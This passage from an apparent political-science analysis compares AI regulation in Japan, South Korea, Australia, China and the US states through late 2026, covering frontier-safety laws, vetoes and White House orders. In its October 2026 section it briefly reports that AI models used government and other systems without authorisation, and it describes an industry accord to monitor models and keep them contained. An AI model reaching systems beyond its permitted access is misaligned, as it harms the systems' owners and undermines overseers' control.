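The government's reasons closely match the growth mechanism. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, began its case for the bill by showing how far Japan lagged in AI. The country ranked 12th in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion compared with $67.2 billion in the United States, and only 9% of individuals used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. But on the same page the Cabinet Office reported that 77% of Japanese people thought AI needed regulation, a larger share than in the United States, Germany or China, so the law's lack of penalties is unlikely to reflect public demand.

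Party explains very little of this. The LDP led the government before, during and after the change. By 2025 it needed opposition votes, and it got them easily. The Constitutional Democratic Party, the main centre-left opposition, voted for the bill in the upper house, as did the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People (Asia News Network's *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025). In the lower house committee, only the Communists and the left-wing Reiwa party voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The Communist speaker wanted a ban on military AI. The split was therefore between the centre-left and the parties further left, as one would expect from Chueri and Törnberg's findings.

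Japan, like Britain, retreated from a plan to regulate AI rather than from an existing law. The LDP draft and the Cabinet Office paper were serious proposals for binding duties, and the government gave them up within a year. But Japan had no general AI law before 2025, so the AI Promotion Act added slightly to its rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* places the Act in a long tradition of "soft law", meaning guidance that companies follow without legal compulsion, which supports the view that Japan had never regulated AI in the first place.

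The plan has since come back. In April 2026 an LDP subcommittee asked the government to consider penalties for companies that refuse to report to it. Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토…딥페이크·저작권 침해 대응 강화* lists the subcommittee's main concerns as deepfakes and foreign AI services that imitate Japanese anime characters, which have little to do with frontier safety. By November the proposals had moved closer to the 2024 draft. A Cabinet Office working group suggested safety duties for providers of AI above a certain level of performance, enforced by orders that carry penalties (日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026). Later that month a government panel outlined a bill (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $628,000, and the maximum prison term at a year, but these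 figures come from one small news site, and parliament has not yet passed the bill.

Japan was still pursuing growth while it drafted these penalties. In July 2026 parliament loosened the privacy law to help AI developers, who had complained about having to get each person's consent to use sensitive data (The Japan News' *Japan Govt Seeks to Boost AI Development With Looser Data Protection Regulations*, 2026). This time the Constitutional Democrats voted against the change, according to *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*. A government can evidently relax one set of rules to help AI and tighten another, which is hard to explain by a general pressure to deregulate.

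### South Korea's binding law

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act with support from both main parties on 26 December 2024, the same day that Japan's council settled for a law without sanctions. The centre-left Democratic Party held the majority in the Assembly, which had impeached the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, twelve days earlier for declaring martial law. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, and the Act came into force under him on 22 January 2026.

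The Act's safety duties apply to systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, the figure Biden's order had used for its reporting rules. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain results and keep a human in charge. Providers of generative AI must label what it produces.

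South Korea's law puts little pressure on companies. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the EU's is €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales. After companies pressed for more time, the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The threshold is high enough that officials expected few if any existing models to meet it at first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions against 15 goals for rules that would help governments learn about AI risks, and concluded that South Korea, like the others, could do considerably more.

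A retreat from safety should be measured against a country's own earlier position, and South Korea had no general AI law before this one. Kraus instead compares the law with the EU's, counting it as part of the shift away from safety because some commentators called it "far more innovation-friendly". Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, write that in August 2026 South Korea had a comprehensive statute alongside policies to develop the industry. Japan, by contrast, relied on guidance, information requests and public disclosure.

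South Korea is a valuable case because it was under so much pressure to turn away from AI safety. Its economy grew by only about 1% in 2025. It has its own AI developers, and Lee wanted to make it one of the world's top three AI powers. It also relies on American troops for its defence and spent much of 2025 negotiating over tariffs. In November it promised Washington that its rules on online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. As in Europe, the clearest concession was about platforms, and the AI law took effect two months later.

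Neither version of the partisan explanation fits South Korea well. Lee was a new president from another party and could have asked his majority in the Assembly to rewrite the law, but he kept it. But his party had helped pass it, so this is a weak test of whether new governments discard their rivals' projects.

### Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models, whose risks are hard to foresee. Developers and the companies using their systems would have had to test the systems, manage risks, keep records, allow for human control and let people challenge decisions. Ed Husic, the industry minister, asked for views on three ways to impose the guardrails: amending existing laws, adapting them through a new framework law, or writing a separate AI Act.

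Labor won re-election in May 2025 with a larger majority, so it had the votes for any of the three. But Husic lost his place in the cabinet. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws left any gaps. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. In December the government published a National AI Plan that left the guardrails out and relied on existing laws and regulators.

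Australia's is one of the clearest reversals in the comparison. The same centre-left party proposed binding rules and dropped them 15 months later, after strengthening its hold on parliament. Husic continued to call for an AI Act from the back benches. He still belonged to the same party as his former ministerial colleagues, but he no longer held office.

The Australian government still supported some safety work. In November 2025 it announced an AI safety institute with A$29.9 million in funding, a year and a half after promising in Seoul to work with other countries' institutes. As in Britain, ministers were more willing to pay for testing than to require it.

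American pressure could have contributed, since the plan came well after Trump's return and Australia depends on the United States for its defence. Yet in the same month the government began enforcing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, over the objections of large American companies. Voters had strong views on that ban, but few had heard of the guardrails. Unlike fear of Washington, Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that the government would treat the two policies differently.

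### China and the race

China has no party competition, and it has kept adding binding rules while trying to catch up with the United States. According to 殿村 and colleagues, the 2023 rules that introduced security assessments for chatbots also require generative AI providers to prevent discrimination in their models, with fines for violations. In 2025 regulators made it compulsory to label AI-generated content, and the government also set a target for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach 70% use by 2027. The rules have not stopped Chinese developers from keeping up. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best American ones. This counts against the claim that competition forces governments to deregulate, because few governments feel more competitive pressure. But much of Chinese AI law is about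 controlling what people can read, which the Communist Party values for its own survival, so it is weaker evidence of whether a government would make sacrifices to prevent an accident or a biological attack. Competition also had some effect, as regulators softened the 2023 rules before issuing them and exempted models that companies don't offer to the public.

### How much of the structural explanation survives

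| | Party in government | Earlier position | Direction of change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | LDP (conservative) throughout | Proposals for duties on frontier developers, early 2024 | Away from binding rules, then back towards them | December 2024 to May 2025; draft bill in November 2026 |
| **South Korea** | Conservative president, then centre-left from June 2025 | No general AI law | Towards binding rules, with small fines and a grace period | Passed December 2024; in force January 2026 |
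| **Australia** | Labor (centre-left) throughout | Ten mandatory guardrails proposed, September 2024 | Away from binding rules; safety institute created | December 2025 |
| **China** | Communist Party, without competition | Binding rules on generative AI since 2023 | Towards more binding rules | 2023 onwards |

Whether the pattern holds depends on what counts as a turn. Only the United States turned if that means repealing a rule on frontier AI. If it means giving up a plan or a demand for binding rules, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Australia turned, while South Korea and the EU did not. In the earlier illustrative calculation, five of seven governments turning favoured shared pressures by about 11 to 1. The real odds are lower because these governments were watching one another.

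Pressure for growth and competition therefore doesn't reliably stop a government from regulating AI. South Korea needed growth and had companies to protect, and it regulated anyway. These pressures may still affect how much a government requires of companies and how soon. South Korea's small fines and grace period look like concessions to the same pressures that ended Australia's guardrails.

A simpler difference between the two groups may also be whether they had passed a law by the end of 2024. The EU and South Korea had, and both kept their laws' duties on the most capable models. Britain, Canada and Australia still had only bills, promises or proposals, and all three let these go over the next year and a half. Japan had just dropped its own proposals. Biden's order was in force too, but a president could revoke it without Congress. On this reading, the shared pressures were strong enough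 to stop a new law but not to repeal an existing one. This explanation was drawn from a handful of cases after the fact and would need testing on others, but it fits these cases better than the claim that every government under pressure turned.

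## Does party predict AI law among the American states?

Japan, South Korea and Australia differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of party. Comparing American states comes closer to Mill's method of difference. The left-right version of partisan theory predicts stricter rules in Democratic states, while the structural explanation predicts little difference between the parties.

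Party is a poor predictor of whether a state passes any AI laws. It better predicts whether a state regulates frontier models, though this may be partly because of federal rather than state politics.

### Votes from before ChatGPT

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) collected 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022, only 27 of which became law. They examined which states passed an AI law and, separately, which legislators voted for one.

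States passed fewer AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high. They passed more when Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, but this result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology, the state's vote for Trump and adoption by neighbouring states made no clear difference. The lack of a clear effect from neighbours makes Galton's problem a little less worrying for these early years.

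The economic results only weakly support the structural explanation. The count includes laws that promote AI as well as laws that restrict it, so a Utah law that set up a partnership between universities and companies counts the same as a limit on facial recognition. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers in hard times feared seeming indifferent to jobs if they took up AI, whereas in the growth mechanism a weak economy makes politicians more eager to promote it. The inflation rate is national, so it is the same for every state in a given year and can't explain why one state acted and another didn't. Unemployment also peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short.

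The voting data cover more than 1,700 votes on 32 roll calls. On consumer-protection bills, such as bans on discriminatory software, Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes (84% against 99.8%). On other AI bills, many of them about economic development, party made no clear difference. Votes on AI became more partisan over the period, and by the last year they divided the parties more than the average vote on other subjects.

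Even on consumer protection, then, most Republicans voted yes. These votes probably understate the disagreement, because bills that reach a final vote usually pass and bills that party leaders blocked never appear in the data. A bigger limitation is that the data stop in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release and well before the main dispute over frontier AI. The data are consistent with Jacobson and colleagues' case studies, in which the parties already differed over discrimination, but can't show how legislators would divide over catastrophic risk.

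### The count in mid-2026

Much more legislation has passed since then. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 109 new AI laws in the first half of the year. By 1 July, 61% of states with Republican trifectas had enacted at least one, compared with 69% of states with Democratic trifectas.

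That gap depends on very few states. There were 23 Republican and 16 Democratic trifectas at the time, so the percentages represent 14 Republican states and 11 Democratic ones. A fifteenth Republican state would have roughly halved the gap.

Whether a state enacted an AI law is a crude measure, though, and the subjects of the laws are more informative. In 2025 only California and New York, both under Democrats, passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. In the first half of 2026, eight states with Republican trifectas and six with Democratic ones passed such laws or similar ones. Iowa and Washington state restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Nebraska and Connecticut limited or regulated AI-driven pricing. The parties still disagreed about details, and Republican-backed chatbot bills were more likely to require strict age checks and parental oversight.

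The White House may have contributed to this agreement. In December 2025 Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws but exempted child safety from the federal law he wanted Congress to pass, so legislators could take up that subject without conflict. Babwah Brennen thinks the exemption may have softened the order's effect, but that chatbots would probably have attracted attention anyway.

Democratic states might also regulate AI more because their legislatures have more resources, meaning more staff, better pay and longer sessions. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024. Democrats controlled six of the ten legislatures with the most resources, while Republicans controlled eight of the ten with the fewest. Kentucky, North Dakota and Idaho, all Republican, had introduced one AI bill each. But Texas ranked 24th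 for resources and 7th for AI bills, and Virginia ranked 33rd for resources and 5th for bills. Parinandi and colleagues also accounted for legislative resources in their earlier data and found no clear effect on which states adopted laws. Resources may explain some of the difference in the number of bills, but they aren't a good reason to dismiss party as a factor.

### Three frontier laws, all in Democratic states

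California passed the first American law on frontier safety, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois became the third state in July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

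No other state had passed a comparable law by late November 2026. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists the same three laws and a narrower one in Connecticut, which covers whistleblowers and companies' internal channels for reporting risks. California added to its own rules in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

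All three states have Democratic trifectas, as the left-right version of partisan theory predicts. But three is a small sample, and three trifectas picked at random from the 39 would all be Democratic about 6% of the time. The laws also aren't independent, since Illinois legislators modelled theirs on California's. And 13 of the 16 Democratic trifectas had not passed a frontier law, so Democratic control is not enough to produce one.

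Individual legislators were less divided than this map suggests. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, so almost every Republican who voted supported it.

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, also wrote a frontier AI bill in Utah, and its fate may explain the pattern among the states better than ideology does. The bill, HB 286, used California's thresholds and much of its content. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, as well as child protection plans for popular chatbots, and to report incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. Then on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*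 (2026). The bill died in the Senate.

The White House also opposed frontier laws in Democratic states, but a letter from Trump's staff is unlikely to deter Democrats in Illinois. Party may therefore matter because it gives the president influence over some legislatures and not others, even where legislators in both parties would accept similar rules. If so, the gap between the states should shrink under a president who doesn't object to such laws. If the gap instead reflects a left-right disagreement over these laws, it should remain.

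One bill is weak evidence for this, and it might have failed anyway. Republican voters did not punish its author, Fiefia, who challenged a sitting state senator in the June primary and won with 69.5% of the vote, though they may have decided on other issues. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

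### Democrats who vetoed, weakened and delayed

California could have had a frontier law a year earlier, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Democratic legislature had passed the bill that year. It would have required developers of large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and undergo yearly audits. It would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

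The bill had split both Democrats and the industry. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, was among the critics who said it would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes Newsom's main objection, that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. But he also pointed out, near the start of the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

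Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. The governor, his party and the local industry were the same, so none of them can explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The content had changed a great deal. The new bill dropped the audits, the board and the duties for computing suppliers, and mostly required companies to disclose what they were doing. The announcement from the California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as good for innovation as well as safety.

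This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because other things had changed too. Trump had returned to office, Congress had tried to block state AI laws, and an expert group Newsom convened after the veto had recommended transparency rules. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) also describes the year of negotiations that produced the law as tumultuous.

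New York's law was similarly weakened. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, agreed to sign only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and added an office to oversee developers.

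Colorado's Democrats retreated furthest. In 2024 they passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination when they used AI for decisions on jobs, housing and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it. Legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers.

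By then the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado over the original law, although no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the rewrite, but they can't have started it, because Polis had wanted changes since he signed the law, when Biden was still president.

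Colorado also contradicts the idea that governments with an AI law by the end of 2024 kept it. Its law had not yet taken effect, so it was easier to abandon, much as the EU found it easier to delay its high-risk rules than to withdraw rules already in force. In both places, lawmakers eased duties that would have fallen on many ordinary businesses. Concern for growth would give them a reason to do that, and in Colorado the lawmakers were Democrats.

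Governors of both parties have opposed bills like Colorado's AI law. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, threatened to veto one in 2024 and again in 2025, and it failed both times. Virginia seems to fit a party explanation better, because a Democratic governor signed Colorado's bill and Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar one that the Democratic legislature had passed in 2025. Democrats gained full control of Virginia in January 2026, the year in which Babwah Brennen saw a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination across the states.

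### Republicans who regulate

In Texas, a Republican first proposed a Colorado-style bill, which Langehennig described in January 2025 as one of the most comprehensive AI bills in the country. The law that Governor Greg Abbott signed that June was much narrower for private companies. It bans AI developed for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or breaking discrimination law, and makes a company liable for discrimination only if it was intentional. Idaho's legislators had also saved their 2019 bill by narrowing it.

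In 2024, Utah's Republicans began requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and in 2025 they added rules for mental health chatbots. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" in December 2025. It would give parents control over their children's use of chatbots, bar insurers from relying on AI alone to reject a claim, and keep data centre costs off residents' electricity bills.

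These measures suggest that Republicans do not oppose all AI regulation, though none of them deals with catastrophic risk. A bill's subject predicts Republican support better than whether it regulates AI. Republicans tend to support bills on child safety, fraud and electricity, but oppose duties to prevent unintended discrimination. Frontier safety bills seem to fall somewhere in between. Republicans have voted for them in Illinois and a Republican wrote one in Utah, but no Republican-controlled state has enacted one yet.

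### What the developers would accept

Party can't explain why Democratic states passed some frontier bills and not others. The positions of the leading developers do a little better:

| Bill | Control of the state | Main requirements | Known positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047** (2024) | Democratic | Precautions against catastrophe, audits, a state board | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously for | Vetoed |
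| **California SB 53** (2025) | Democratic | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Anthropic for | Signed |
| **New York RAISE Act** (2025) | Democratic | Similar to SB 53 after amendment | Industry groups against the stricter version | Signed after weakening |
| **Utah HB 286** (2026) | Republican | Safety and child protection plans, incident reports | White House against | Died in the Senate |
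| **Illinois SB 315** (2026) | Democratic | Similar to SB 53, with annual audits | OpenAI and Anthropic for; trade group TechNet concerned about audits | Signed |
| **Massachusetts Senate provisions** (2026) | Democratic | Independent review of risks at least every 120 days | Anthropic for; OpenAI against | Undecided in mid-November |

The bill that met the broadest opposition from developers failed, and the one that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported passed almost unanimously. But companies object most to demanding bills, and a governor might dislike those bills for the same reasons without any pressure from companies, so the table can't show whether company pressure affected the outcomes.

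Regulation can also lead to industry support. OpenAI fought SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026, after two large states had passed similar laws and a third added fairly little to its costs. On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework that Mondaq describes as designed to match all three states' rules. Industry objections also sometimes fail, as when TechNet worried that audits would leave private firms to make "highly subjective" judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), but Illinois still required the audits.

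Agreement seems easiest to reach on transparency. In October 2026 the conservative American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute's support is another sign that a modest frontier law doesn't have to divide the parties.

Massachusetts is the best test of whether a state will go further over OpenAI's objections. Under provisions its Senate passed in July 2026, outside evaluators would judge how likely a model is to cause a disaster, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They would publish their findings, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing a model. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI official compared the Illinois audit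 to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He argued that the review would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks. Anthropic praised the proposal as the strongest in the country.

Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat who was trying to attract AI companies, had left such rules out of her own economic development bill. In mid-November that bill was still with negotiators from the two chambers, who have until 5 January 2027 to agree (NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026)). If they keep the reviews and Healey signs, a Democratic state will have overruled one of the two best-known developers. If they drop them, the cause could be lobbying, the governor's hopes for investment or a dispute over another part of a large bill.

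### Why California regulates its own industry

California was the first state to regulate frontier AI, even though it has the most companies and investment to lose. Under the simplest version of the industry-power mechanism, it would be expected to regulate frontier AI least.

Lindblom's theory can be consistent with this if companies would gain nothing by leaving. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, like the EU's AI Act, apply to any developer whose models people there can use, wherever the company is based. To avoid all three laws, a company would have to stop offering its models in those states, which Illinois lawmakers estimated make up about 40% of the American AI market. This also helps explain why New York and Illinois, which have far fewer frontier developers, passed much the same law as California.

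Industry power may still have affected how strict the laws are. Governor Newsom vetoed California's stricter bill and signed the milder one, while the toughest surviving proposal is in Massachusetts, where none of the largest developers has its headquarters. Two states are too few to establish a pattern, and Newsom may have vetoed the bill only for the reasons he gave. But this evidence suggests that the industry's presence limited California's requirements without preventing the state from regulating.

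### Washington's attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried to pre-empt state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most of them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove the moratorium.

The margin overstates the agreement, because Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort for a moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Still, seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and DeSantis later opposed reviving it. State officials want to keep their powers whichever party controls Washington, so whether a Republican holds state or federal office can matter more than party on pre-emption.

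Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Under the order, the attorney general set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put states with "onerous" AI laws at risk of losing some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law, Broadband Breakfast reports.

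The order's effect is hard to measure. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, but the number of laws had fallen only from 121 to 109. Federal pressure may have discouraged some legislatures. Another explanation for part of the drop is that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. States that had not enacted an AI law in 2026 had more broadband money at stake, an average of $921 million compared with $742 million for those that had, but much of that difference came from California, whose legislature was still in session. Babwah Brennen found no simple pattern by party or funding.

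A pre-emption law would have more force than an order, and some Democrats were open to one. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing such a freeze. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules on developers. Such rules make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

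The November 2026 elections made broad pre-emption much less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the responsible Senate committee, opposes a comprehensive override. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) also cites a letter against pre-emption from 26 attorneys general of both parties.

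Democrats can't easily protect the state laws either. They lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to overcome Trump's veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the task force and Trump's other executive measures remain in place. At the beginning of December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding or protecting the states' frontier laws.

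The same elections set up the best test of party so far, because Democrats won full control of six more states. If party drives frontier regulation, several of those six should pass laws in 2027 while comparable Republican states don't. The results will be harder to interpret because AI had become an election issue in its own right. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. New laws in the six states would be weak evidence for party if Republican legislatures passed them too. The first sign of whether they will may come from Utah, where Fiefia now has a seat in the chamber that stopped his bill.

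## Did policy move again in 2026 while the same parties governed?

Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout 2026, as Democrats don't take over Congress until January 2027. Labour in Britain, the Liberals in Canada, the LDP in Japan and von der Leyen's Commission in Brussels were also still in power at the end of the year. Comparing these governments' policies over time can therefore show whether policy can change without a change of governing party, but not what caused the turn of 2025.

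### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report published by Prairie Public, singles out this announcement among the developments that "spooked" federal officials and led the White House to back some safety measures.

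By late May the White House had drafted an order and invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the event after a night of pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China.

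He signed a revised version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, which could be earlier than the public release. Several news reports described it as coming before public release.

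No company has to take part. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves new drugs, but both the May draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing or approval.

The two versions make an unusually clean comparison because the president, his party and the reported danger were the same in May and June, and the review period is the main difference Lennett found between the texts. Either the lobbying or Trump's worry about China, which the lobbyists may have encouraged, probably shortened the government's access by 60 days. Neither explains why the scheme was voluntary, because the draft was already voluntary before Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks intervened that night.

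CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying new models. He also expected the order to apply only to models that bring a real jump in cyber capabilities, as Mythos did, and not to every new version. If he is right, the order will burden the companies very little.

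Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called this a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach. That fairly describes what the White House was willing to say, but in substance the order partly restores Biden's policy, which Democratic senator Mark Warner said the administration had "hastily dismantled in its first year". Trump's order covers far less than Biden's did, since it applies only to cyber capabilities and only if the developer agrees. In the same month, the White House told national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026).

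### The accord and a duty without penalties

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to keep the models out of systems they weren't supposed to reach. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor and a board committee would provide further checks.

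*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump called this "self-policing" and that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Crowell & Moring overstated the difference from June in thinking that the White House had gone in the opposite direction. The June scheme was also voluntary, and the accord covers more kinds of danger. But government agencies were to do the testing under the June scheme, while each company hires its own auditor under the accord.

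The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary promises can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The same day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". This large change in official language had no safety content, which is a good reason not to measure policy by counting words.

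The administration came closest to compelling AI companies to act in October. Trump had just announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. The task force responded that reporting and fixing such incidents was a matter of national security and was mandatory for companies. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. But the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

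Its legal force is also doubtful. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches, which suggests they weren't already. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump on both the risks of AI and the consequences of excessive regulation.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the accord's first deadlines, which officials and the six companies set on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Most of the promised controls were therefore not yet in place in early December.

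Some Republicans in Congress were willing to go further. The draft that Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June would have frozen state laws, but it also imposed binding duties on large frontier developers. They would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have received $300 million over three years, roughly ten times its current budget. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, as Lau and colleagues report. None of this had become law, but it suggests that a Republican could support more than the voluntary measures the White House preferred.

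### Britain under Burnham

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026. In September he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a global agreement on AI. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented Britain as an honest broker.

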